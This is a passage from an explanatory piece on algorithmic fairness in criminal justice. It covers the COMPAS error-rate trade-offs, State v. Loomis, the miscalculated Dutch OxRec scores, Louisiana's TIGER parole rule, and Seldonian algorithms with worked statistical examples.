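A developer can remove the gap only by creating another. If the developer lowered the first group's false positive rate to 19 percent and kept the PPV at 60 percent, the score would miss 72 percent of that group's reoffenders instead of 35 percent. Alternatively, the developer could equalise both error rates, for example at 30 percent false positives and 35 percent false negatives. A high-risk label would then be correct for 68 percent of the people who got it in the first group and 48 percent in the second. Chouldechova thinks unequal predictive values may be the best option in some cases, and notes that a separate cutoff for each group can produce them. When the groups are races, separate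 cutoffs mean that two people with the same score could get different labels because of their race.

The identity makes some gap unavoidable, but a more accurate score can make it smaller. With a PPV of 80 percent and an FNR of 20 percent, the false positive rates in the example would be 20 and 9 percent. A developer therefore can't excuse a large gap just because some gap is unavoidable.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores that are probabilities. They set three conditions:

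- Calibration within groups: in each group, 30 percent of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the score predicts perfectly or the two groups reoffend at the same rate.

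The proof starts from calibration, which makes the scores in a group add up to its number of reoffenders. The group's average score is therefore p, the share who reoffend. If non-reoffenders average x and reoffenders average y, then (1 − p)x + py = p, so x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). In the group where half reoffend, x equals 1 − y. In the group where 30 percent reoffend, x equals three-sevenths of 1 − y. The balance conditions require the same x and the same y in both groups, and the only pair that fits both equations is x = 0 and y = 1. Every non-reoffender then scores 0 and every reoffender scores 1, which is perfect prediction.

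If the groups reoffend at the same rate, the two equations are identical and the conflict disappears. Giving everyone the same score would then meet all three conditions, although a judge couldn't use it to tell who is riskier. Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can nearly meet all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' reoffending rates are nearly equal.

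Neither exception applies to COMPAS in Broward County. The two groups' recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51 and 39 percent. When ProPublica compared pairs of defendants, the one who reoffended sooner had the higher score only about two times in three.

### Arrests in place of crimes, and outcomes nobody sees

In all these rates, a new arrest counts as a new crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in a year. Many people who were not arrested again may therefore have reoffended without being caught. This matters most for fairness if police catch offenders at different rates in different groups.

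Suppose that 40 percent of people in each of two groups reoffend, and that police arrest half of the reoffenders in one group and three-quarters in the other. The recorded rates will be 20 and 30 percent. A score fitted to those records could be perfectly calibrated to arrests, and so pass a test like Northpointe's, while rating the second group as riskier even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. ProPublica's test also relies on arrest records, so some of its false positives may be people who committed new crimes but weren't arrested. The Broward data can't show how much of the gap between 51 and 39 percent reflects behaviour rather than policing.

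Courts also can't observe whether the people they detain would have been arrested again if released. Suppose that 100 defendants have a score of 9, and a judge releases the 40 who seem safest for reasons that the score leaves out, such as a relative who has offered them a home. If 12 of the 40 are arrested again, the recorded rate for a score of 9 is 30 percent. If released, the other 60 might have been arrested at the same rate or at up to twice that rate, so the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 30 to 48 percent. A developer who refitted the formula to the people released would use 30 percent for everyone with that score.

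Judges in Broward County had the scores when they made these decisions, so the scores probably affected which outcomes ProPublica could observe. In part of its analysis, ProPublica excluded the time people spent in custody. This corrects for the shorter time in which they could be arrested, but it can't show what they would have done if released. If judges were also stricter with one race, the people they released from the two groups would not be comparable.

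### Lay people and simple formulas

In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether COMPAS was more accurate than people with no training. They recruited 400 participants online and asked each to read short descriptions of 50 defendants from the Broward data and predict whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. On average the participants were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also found that a linear formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS.

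In its response, equivant objected that Dressel and Farid had wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs to predict risk, and that they had no independent sample to validate their results on. The first objection is correct but doesn't affect the comparison of accuracy. The second is stronger, because all the defendants came from one county.

Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues addressed that weakness in 2020, in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. They repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got nearly the same result, but algorithms did better than people on three other data sets. The advantage was especially large when participants were not told after each case whether they had been right. Dressel and Farid had given this feedback, which judges rarely get. Algorithms also did better than people when both had more facts about each defendant.

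The finding about simple formulas has held up better. An earlier study, cited in a concurring opinion in *Loomis*, found that a model using four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a review of newer models, found that logistic regression, a basic statistical method, was about as accurate as more complex techniques. If a simple formula predicts as well as COMPAS, courts gain little accuracy by using a tool whose workings are secret.

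### State v. Loomis

Secrecy was central to the best-known legal challenge to COMPAS. Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His presentence report included high COMPAS scores on all three risk scales, along with a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

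Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, because a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and because the score took account of his sex. His expert witness testified that the court didn't know which state's population COMPAS had compared him with.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in July 2016. On secrecy, Bradley wrote that Loomis could see the scores and check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report. That lets a defendant catch a wrong entry, such as an arrest that never happened, but not a badly chosen weight. On individual sentencing, the court held that a score could help a judge who also considered other factors. On sex, it accepted that a tool would misclassify both men and women if it ignored the difference in their reoffending rates. Broward County's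 results support this. ProPublica estimated that 61.2 percent of men rated high risk there reoffended within two years, but only 47.5 percent of women, so the same label overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but the county didn't use it.

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, within limits. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not be the determining factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any presentence report with COMPAS scores has to list these limits and warn that:

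- the company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin's population, and its users must keep monitoring and updating it as populations change;
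- the company developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The fourth warning, about distribution shift, was justified. Studies in other states had mixed results. A 2007 report for California's prison service found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there, while a 2010 study found that the general score met the usual standard but the violence score did not.

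The limits are hard to enforce. Ruling out supervision in the community often means prison, so a judge who gives the score some weight in deciding on supervision also gives it weight in deciding on prison. Loomis's judge had not seen the five warnings, but he later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. An appeal court can test that distinction only by reading the judge's stated reasons. Justice Abrahamson noted that the lawyers could answer few of the court's questions about how COMPAS worked, and she objected that her colleagues had nevertheless refused a brief from Northpointe.

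Loomis then petitioned the US Supreme Court. Wisconsin's lawyers, Schimel and Tseytlin (2017), said in their *Brief in Opposition* that the judge had considered the assessment without basing the sentence on it. The Court declined to hear the case, so the Wisconsin ruling binds only that state's courts.

### Whether the conflict defeats risk scores

Critics can argue that a method which must treat one group worse by some reasonable standard has no place in decisions about liberty. Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates can lead to unequal punishment. If a high-risk label adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average gap between people in two groups who do not reoffend is that amount multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With Broward's rates and a label that added one year, black defendants who were not arrested again would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than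 their white counterparts. Longer criminal records explain only part of the gap in false positive rates. After adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, Chouldechova found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk label were still 1.72 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

This calculation is hypothetical, because ProPublica compared scores with later arrests and did not measure how judges used the scores. *Algorithmic fairness*, a later account of the dispute, goes too far when it attributes lighter sentences and more parole for white reoffenders to the errors that ProPublica found. The section on OxRec and TIGER covers the evidence on how judges act on scores.

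Defenders of risk scores reply that abandoning them would not remove the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues note that their theorem applies equally to risk estimates made by people. A judge who decides whom to detain also makes false positives and false negatives, and the identity connects those error rates to the same differences between groups. The judge's errors are harder to measure because judges rarely record a probability. Chouldechova adds that many studies have found data-driven tools more accurate than professional judgement, and she argues against abandoning them over negative headlines.

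This is a good argument against treating judges as a neutral alternative, but it does not show that COMPAS improves on them. The participants in the prediction experiments were not judges, and judges hear evidence that a short description leaves out. A direct comparison is also difficult because nobody knows what the people whom judges detained would have done if released. Judges may also weigh things that no forecast covers, such as how much punishment the crime deserves.

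The theorem therefore seems to require courts to choose between definitions of fairness, not to reject every score, and the right choice depends on what the score is for. If officials use a high score to offer someone drug treatment or housing, people wrongly rated high risk get help they may not have needed, and equal predictive values are a sensible aim. If a high score means jail before trial, people wrongly rated high risk lose their freedom, and the case for equal false positive rates is much stronger. Setting the cutoff for a high score involves a similar judgement. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false alarm, which would favour a low cutoff and so more false alarms.

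In Broward County, nobody asked the public about these choices. The company designed the score and set the bands, and the racial gap in errors became widely known only after reporters requested the records. Wisconsin warns judges that a racial disparity may exist, but doesn't tell them how large it is or what to do about it. To make the choice openly, a court system or legislature would have to state which errors it wants to equalise, and publish the error rates for each group and how it measures reoffending. Developers could then try to build a score that meets the chosen definition, which is the kind of requirement Seldonian algorithms are designed to enforce.

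## OxRec and TIGER: risk scores in daily use

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute assumed that the software calculated the score its designers intended. Dutch probation officers used a risk score called OxRec from 2018, and for years the software did not calculate it as intended. The formula was public, unlike that of COMPAS, but the errors went unnoticed until a government inspectorate read the code. Dutch officers could disagree with the score, but Louisiana law uses a score called TIGER to determine who may ask for parole.

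### How OxRec turns answers into a percentage

Three Dutch organisations, together known as the probation service, advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicted people. An officer works through a questionnaire on nine areas of the person's life, such as housing, addiction and criminal record, and must then fill in OxRec (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool) before giving a final estimate of the risk of reoffending. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, published by the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate in February 2026, reports that officers used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

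Researchers at the University of Oxford published OxRec in 2016. They fitted it to the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners using Cox regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each characteristic raises or lowers the rate at which something happens. Each characteristic has a fixed number. The software adds up the numbers that apply to a person and uses a formula to convert the total into a percentage. For violent reoffending, being a woman subtracts 1.364 and misusing drugs adds 0.4117. In a Cox model, these numbers mean a woman reoffends at about a quarter of the rate of an otherwise identical man, and drug misuse raises the rate by about half.

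The Dutch version uses 13 characteristics and predicts reoffending within one and two years. For reoffending of any kind, it labels a risk below 30 percent low, 30 to 50 percent medium, and above 50 percent high. For violent reoffending, the cutoffs are 10 and 30 percent.

### Three faults in the code

The Inspectorate compared the probation service's code with the published formula and found three faults, all present since 2018:

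- The software swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people not in prison. The prisoners' formula gives higher percentages, so prisoners' scores came out too low and other people's too high.
- It treated prisoners held for less than six months as if they were not in prison. Because of the swap, these people got the prisoners' formula after all, which was the right one.
- For general reoffending, it used 0.512 instead of 0.571 as the number for drug problems, which made the scores of people with such problems too low.

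The first two faults cancelled out for short-term prisoners, so a programmer who corrected only the swap would have created a new error for them. The third fault was small, but it could change a person's label from high to medium. By a rough calculation, someone with a drug problem and a true score of 51 percent would have got 49 percent.

The probation service had also left out two inputs. The original tool asks about severe mental illness, such as psychosis, but the Dutch researchers who supplied the test data had no records of it, so the software assumed that nobody had such an illness. This made scores too low for people who did. The service dropped migration background because using it would have discriminated directly by ethnicity. The software instead gave everyone 30.75 percent of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75 percent of the Swedish prisoners had one. The Inspectorate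 objects that this method suits an estimate for a whole population but gives wrong results for individuals. The weights in such a model depend on one another, so removing an input properly requires refitting them all.

### How many scores were wrong

To measure the combined effect, the Inspectorate took every possible combination of inputs, more than 2.9 million, and calculated each score in the intended way and in the service's way. The percentages always differed, but the label often stayed the same:

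| Share of input combinations | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Label too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Label too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For general reoffending, 75 percent of the scores were too low, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. The rest were too high, by an average of 6.2 points. Some errors in each direction exceeded 15 points.

The press release *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) rounds the 21 percent of wrong labels up to about a quarter of recommendations. Neither figure measures the share of actual recommendations that were wrong, because the simulation counts every combination once, however rare it is among real people. The simulation also appears to count the omission of migration background as an error, although the service had a legal reason for leaving it out.

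Equal counting may even have affected whether the simulation found more underestimates or overestimates. OxRec sorts time in prison into four bands, and three of them cover six months or more. If the simulation gave the bands equal weight, three-quarters of its cases were longer-term prisoners, whose scores the swap made too low. The probation service also uses OxRec for suspects and for convicted people who are not in prison, and the swap made the scores of both groups too high. If most of the people it assesses are in these groups, overestimates may have been more common in practice than in the simulation.

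Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, thinks the Inspectorate overstated the problem. In NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026), he says that when he simulated 100,000 people, predicted risk differed by about 1 percent on average. He adds that no more than 3 percent of people in comparable samples have a severe mental illness, so leaving out that factor would matter little overall.

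Fazel's average does not necessarily contradict the Inspectorate's results. If he let overestimates and underestimates offset each other, large errors could produce a small average. Averaged this way, the errors the Inspectorate found for general reoffending come to only about 2 points too low, although the typical error was about 5 points. For violent reoffending, the typical error it found was about 1 point. Fazel's objection about rare conditions is sound, but it does little to reassure a court dealing with someone who has psychosis. The best way to settle the question would be to recalculate the scores of real people from the stored answers.

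### Swedish numbers for Dutch suspects

Distribution shift would have been a problem even if the code had been correct. The Swedish data came from people who were in prison between 2001 and 2009, while the Dutch service applies the tool to people today, some of whom have not been convicted.

Before adopting OxRec, the service asked the tool's developers to test it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. Such tools are commonly measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not reoffend. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. OxRec's AUC was 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands. The Dutch group had more drug use and more violent offences than the Swedish one, yet reoffended less, so OxRec greatly overestimated the Dutch group's risk.

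The developers responded by recalibrating OxRec, lowering everyone's score in the same way until the average was right. This did not change how much each characteristic counts. Suppose the Swedish formula gives a risk of 40 percent to people who misuse drugs and 20 percent to everyone else, and the two groups are equally large. If the true Dutch rate is 15 percent in both groups, halving every score makes the average correct, but people who misuse drugs still get 20 percent and everyone else gets 10 percent.

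This explains why Fazel and the Inspectorate can disagree about whether OxRec relies on old Swedish data. Fazel says it doesn't, because the developers revised the model for Dutch use and published the results in a peer-reviewed journal. The Inspectorate agrees that the developers recalibrated the model, but points out that the numbers for the individual characteristics are still Swedish. Both statements are accurate, but the Inspectorate's point matters more to the person being scored.

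Dutch officers also define 11 of the 13 characteristics differently from the original data. For example, a person in the original data counted as employed with at least four hours of paid work a month, but Dutch officers also count volunteering and caring for children. The researchers who ran the Dutch test acknowledged that these differences may have made the predictions worse.

### Why nobody noticed for seven years

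The Dutch test examined the formula before the probation service put its own version into use. Nobody tested the code that officers used in the same way, so the AUC of 0.68 does not measure how well the faulty version predicted. A programmer would have exposed the swap by working out a few cases by hand from the published formula and comparing the answers with the program's, which is a basic software test. The Inspectorate found that there were too few tests to catch the error and that predictions were not regularly checked against later convictions.

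Officers were badly placed to notice because the software showed them a believable percentage but not how much each answer had contributed to it. They also often don't find out whether the people they assess reoffend. No single person or committee was responsible for the algorithms, and knowledge about them was spread across three organisations.

The swapped formulas and the mistyped number are ordinary programming errors that would have done the same damage in a formula written by hand. The Swedish numbers are a different problem, because they were learned from data that did not match the people assessed. Retraining would fix that mismatch but not the programming errors. It would also bring back a problem familiar from COMPAS, because nobody knows what people kept in prison would have done if released.

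### Neighbourhood and income

Two of the 13 inputs, a neighbourhood score and a person's income level, raised concerns about discrimination. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that a neighbourhood score can act as a proxy for ethnicity, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas. The service replied that OxRec included no question about ethnicity, and the minister responsible said that the score reflected socio-economic status. The Inspectorate notes that neither explained why the score could not also be a proxy for ethnicity.

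The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes both inputs as likely proxies for race or nationality. It says an organisation may use them only under strict conditions, such as showing that they make the predictions substantially better and that no reasonable alternative exists. The probation service never compared OxRec with and without them. It had defended the neighbourhood score by saying that the score changed the result by only 0 to 2 percent on average. Such a small effect limits any discrimination, but it also makes the input much harder to justify.

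Nobody has measured whether OxRec treats people with a migration background worse. In her answers to a member of parliament, Claudia van Bruggen, the state secretary for justice, accepted that neighbourhood and income are statistically related to reoffending and that ignoring such factors could make estimates less realistic (Van Bruggen, 2026, *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Kans op herhaling criminelen jarenlang verkeerd berekend’*). The probation service will remove an input only if its review finds that distinguishing people by that input is unjustified.

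### Suspension

The Inspectorate told the probation service and the ministry about its first findings in mid-2025, but the service did not suspend OxRec until 12 February 2026. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Van Bruggen, 2026), the state secretary attributed the delay to the time needed to prepare new working methods for many officers. At the usual rate, officers would have used the tool about 25,000 times in those seven months. The service had corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025, according to the justice ministry's letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026).

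The service accepted the criticism. In ANP's *Reclassering pauzeert gebruik algoritme na kritiek Inspectie J&V*, Jessica Westerik, speaking for the three organisations, called the conclusions confronting and valuable. Officers now assess risk without OxRec, and colleagues check their work. The service plans to bring the tool back once it has fully verified the software, because it believes OxRec makes advice quicker and more consistent. Van Bruggen expected to report progress to parliament in autumn 2026.

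Nobody knows how many people the errors harmed. The Inspectorate did not examine how the scores affected advice or sentences. The ministry argues that this cannot be established afterwards, because nobody can reconstruct an officer's judgement. Asked whether anyone was known to have been punished too heavily because of an algorithm's estimate, Van Bruggen said no. That answer is weak evidence that there were no such cases, because nobody has looked for them.

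### Whether the officers were a check

The probation service's main defence is that OxRec never made a decision. The service describes the score as a "mirror" for the officer's own judgement. Officers could depart from the score if they gave reasons, and the judge then made the decision. A spokeswoman for the Council for the Judiciary said in ANP's *Slachtofferhulp over kritiek op reclassering* that probation advice is only one of the things judges consider.

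The Inspectorate found several reasons to doubt that officers were an effective check. An internal training podcast told them that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. It also suggested that officers who rated someone medium risk when OxRec rated them low could check whether the score was within a point or two of medium. The software showed the result immediately before asking for the officer's conclusion, so the result was likely to anchor that conclusion. Some of the five officers interviewed said they gave OxRec as much weight as their own estimate, or let it decide doubtful cases. Others said they still had to justify their estimate in full and could depart from the score.

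Officers' final estimates matched OxRec's in 78 percent of cases. That figure can't show how much they deferred to it, because two independent assessors with the same facts would also often agree. A study by the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, which gives better evidence, found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal record had the most influence on officers' conclusions about general reoffending, though the score was not decisive. For violent reoffending, the OxRec score had more influence than any other factor.

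An officer who disagrees with a score can correct that one person's estimate, but this doesn't reveal a fault in the software. Officers are expected to disagree with some scores, so even a badly wrong one looks like an ordinary difference of opinion. At the 2023–24 rate, officers would have run OxRec about 300,000 times from 2019 to 2025 without anyone tracing the swap. To find it, somebody would have had to collect the disagreements and notice that officers tended to rate prisoners as higher risk than the software did, and other people as lower risk.

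Labels can mislead reviewers too. Dutch officers use three other scores for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The high label on one of them, STATIC-99R, starts at a risk of 19.6 percent, while OxRec's high label for general reoffending starts at 50 percent. The software for the sexual-offence scores shows only points and labels, so an officer could easily assume that "high" means the same on STATIC-99R and OxRec.

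Judges also saw the results. The Inspectorate found 97 published Dutch rulings that mention an OxRec estimate. In every case the estimate was for general reoffending, the prediction with the larger errors.

### When the score itself decides

Louisiana's TIGER score leaves officials no such discretion. The state originally used TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) to match prisoners with rehabilitation programmes. Under a law passed in 2024, prisoners who could otherwise seek parole can put their case to the parole board only if they are rated low risk, rather than moderate or high.

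In April 2025 ProPublica and the news site Verite News reported the case of Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner whom TIGER rated a moderate risk. He lost his chance of a parole hearing. The score relies on facts from a prisoner's past, such as age at first arrest and work history before prison, and leaves out anything the prisoner has done to change while inside. Governor Jeff Landry, who signed the law, has defended the state's limits on parole, saying they protect the public and crime victims.

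That is an argument for releasing fewer people, which a legislature is entitled to make, but not for replacing a hearing with a fixed score. A parole board can already refuse a dangerous applicant, so the rule affects only people the board might have released. It also makes small errors much more serious. A two-point error in an OxRec score could change a label that an officer might question, while in Louisiana the same error could end a person's application before anyone considered it. Because the Louisiana score is based on the past, prisoners also cannot improve it by taking courses or behaving well, so they have one less reason to do either.

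### What judges do with a score

Most American scores are advice to a judge, as OxRec was to Dutch officers. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and made release without a cash payment the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson analysed more than a million cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges changed how they set bail, but releases before trial rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), the economist Alex Albright found that judges overrode the lenient default more often for black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate scores, so discretion can bring back a disparity that a score was supposed to limit.

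Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who have high scores because young people reoffend more. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, which looks like an error if the only goal is to predict crime, but a risk score doesn't measure blame.

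All three studies compare decisions before and after a change in the law or between groups of defendants, so other differences could have affected the results. An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem by randomising whether the judge saw a pretrial score in each case. The score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a defendant's age and criminal history. Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (2023) and found that, on average, providing the score had little effect on the judge's decisions. In a later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that providing the score did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that following it automatically would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge.

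The Dane County result is good evidence against replacing a judge with that score, but it comes from one county and one tool. Together with the Dutch findings, it suggests that how much weight people give a score depends on how an organisation presents it. Dutch managers required officers to fill in OxRec and taught them to distrust their own judgement, while American judges were free to ignore a score and often did, which avoids the score's errors but also loses the benefit of its accurate predictions.

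### Whether OxRec counts as AI

The European Union's AI Act imposes strict duties on high-risk AI systems, including some that predict crime. The probation service took no steps to comply because it did not consider OxRec to be AI, since OxRec does not keep learning in use. The Inspectorate replies that the Act's definition covers systems that "may" adapt after deployment, so adaptation is optional. The definition does require a system to infer how to produce its output. The Inspectorate considers that OxRec meets this requirement because a computer derived the numbers from records labelled with who had reoffended, which is supervised machine learning.

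There is also a reasonable argument that OxRec is not AI under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's guidelines on the Act's definition exclude some uses of established methods, such as linear and logistic regression, because they don't go beyond basic data processing. Cox regression, which OxRec uses, is closely related to these methods. The Dutch law journal article *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening* uses OxRec to explore where traditional statistics ends and AI begins.

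On the Inspectorate's reading, the three sexual-offence scores are not AI, because people devised their scoring rules. This is an odd result, since two of those scores have no known validation on a Dutch population, while OxRec does. A person rated high risk has the same interest in an accurate score whether or not the tool counts as AI.

If OxRec is AI, its legality depends partly on how officers use it. The Act bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of that person. The Inspectorate considers OxRec high-risk rather than banned because an officer also weighs other information. The more officers simply adopt the score, the weaker that argument becomes. A rule like Louisiana's, under which the score alone rules out a hearing, would be much harder to defend under the Act.

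High-risk systems must meet requirements for risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Proper accuracy testing should have caught the swapped formulas. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as criminal justice, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). According to the Inspectorate's report, written before the amendment, OxRec has until August 2030 because it was already in use. But under the Act, the duties apply to an existing system earlier if its design changes significantly, and retraining OxRec on Dutch data, as the Inspectorate recommends, could count as such a change.

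## Seldonian algorithms: letting the user limit the chance of harm

Dutch probation officers could overrule OxRec and Wisconsin judges could discount COMPAS, but the people who built the scores chose which errors were unacceptable in training. In 2019 Thomas and colleagues proposed that the user of a learning algorithm, such as a doctor or a court, should name a harm and limit the chance of getting a model that causes too much of it. The designer would then have to guarantee that training keeps the chance within that limit. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories who works with probabilities rather than certainties.

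### What the user specifies

A Seldonian algorithm still optimises an objective function, but the user also supplies two things:

- a harm measure g, which gives every possible model a number, with anything above zero counting as unacceptable;
- a tolerance δ, the largest acceptable chance that training returns an unacceptable model.

The designer must build a training algorithm a that satisfies

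Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the training data and a(D) is the model that the algorithm returns from them. For the résumé line, the employer could define g as the gap between the two groups' average errors, minus 0.1. Any gap above 0.1 would then be unacceptable. For a model that classifies tumours, g could be the share of malignant tumours that it labels benign, minus 0.1 percent.

The probability describes how results would vary across the data sets that training might have received. With δ at 5 percent, at most about one employer in 20 would get a line with too large a gap. Conformal methods, which the next section covers, usually guarantee an average error rate instead.

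The user doesn't need to know which models would break the limit on harm, because the algorithm has to work that out from the data. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, an account of the work for general readers, describes two ways to specify how harm is measured. Someone concerned about fairness can type a formula, for example that the false negative rates for men and women may differ by at most 0.1. A doctor can look at past glucose traces and mark the days with dangerous lows.

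### From data to a decision

The regression algorithms that Thomas and colleagues built work in four steps:

1. Split the data, with 20 percent for choosing a model and 80 percent for testing it.
2. Use the smaller part to choose one candidate that predicts well and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use the larger part to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's g that holds with probability of at least 1 − δ.
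4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise return "no solution found".

The split matters because training compares a huge number of models and tends to select those that look harmless by luck. If each unacceptable model has a 5 percent chance of passing a test, and training tries 20 of them on the same data, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 100 percent. Testing a single candidate on fresh data avoids this problem.

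Chance also affects which candidate the algorithm chooses. In the second step, the algorithm uses the smaller part of the data to predict the test's result. These predictions tend to be optimistic, so in one version of the algorithm Thomas and colleagues double the safety margin at this step. Otherwise the algorithm would often propose models that narrowly fail the test.

Suppose a doctor wants a new rule for mealtime insulin and decides that low glucose may occur on no more than 5 percent of days. Here g is the true share of such days minus 5 percent, and the doctor sets δ at 5 percent as well. The algorithm proposes a rule, and 30 of 1,000 held-out days include a low, or 3 percent. The decision depends on how the algorithm calculates the bound:

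| Held-out days | Method | Margin | Upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Hoeffding's inequality | 3.9 points | 6.9% | No solution found |
| 1,000 | Student's t | 0.9 points | 3.9% | Return the rule |
| 10,000 | Hoeffding's inequality | 1.2 points | 4.2% | Return the rule |

Hoeffding's inequality gives a wide margin because it allows for any pattern of outcomes within a known range. The method based on Student's t-distribution instead uses the spread in the sample. It adds t × s/√m to the observed average, where s is the standard deviation, m is the number of days and t is about 1.65 here. With s at 17.1 percentage points, the margin is 0.9 points. This margin is exact only if the sample average follows a normal distribution (a bell curve).

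If the observed rate stayed at 3 percent, accepting the rule would take about 3,750 days of data with Hoeffding's inequality, which is more than ten years for one patient, and about 200 days with the t method. For yes-or-no outcomes, an exact binomial calculation gives a bound of about 4 percent from 1,000 days without assuming normality, but it doesn't work for the weighted outcomes described below.

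Thomas and colleagues found a similar difference in their résumé example. With a limit of 0.1 on the gap and δ at 5 percent, the Hoeffding version needed about 300,000 applicants to return a line more than half the time, while the t version needed about 10,000. But in the trials the Hoeffding version never returned a line with too large a gap, and the t version did so less than 5 percent of the time. An employer with 1,000 records would usually get no solution from either version.

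### Estimating the effect of doses nobody gave

The insulin example assumes that the patient was already following the new rule on the held-out days. In practice, the doctor wants to know whether the new rule is safe before anyone uses it, and the records were collected under the old rule.

Importance sampling estimates what would have happened under the new rule by giving some of the days under the old rule more weight than others. The weight for a day is the probability that the new rule would choose the dose given that day, divided by the probability that the old rule would choose it.

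Suppose the old rule picked a smaller or a larger dose at random with equal chances, while the new rule would pick the larger dose 90 percent of the time. Each larger-dose day gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each smaller-dose day gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If lows occurred on 16 of 500 larger-dose days and 6 of 500 smaller-dose days, the estimate for the new rule is

(16 × 1.8 + 6 × 0.2)/1,000 = 3 percent

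The estimate is unchanged but less certain. A single day can now count as 1.8 lows, so Hoeffding's margin grows from 3.9 to 7 points. The t bound rises from 3.9 to 4.2 percent.

The margin is much wider if the two rules differ more. If the old rule had picked the larger dose on only one day in 20, each of those days would have a weight of 18, and one extra low among them would raise the estimate by 1.8 points. Hoeffding's margin would be about 70 points, and the t bound would typically be near 6.7 percent, so neither method would accept the new rule. Importance sampling also can't evaluate a dose that the old rule never gave, so somebody has to vary the doses before the algorithm can learn which ones are better.

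### Predicting students' grades

Thomas and colleagues tested the framework on the records of 43,303 Brazilian university students, using nine entrance exam scores to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters on a four-point scale. Linear regression, a small neural network and a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) all predicted grades that were, on average, too high for men and too low for women. The average errors for men and women differed by 0.27 or 0.28 grade points.

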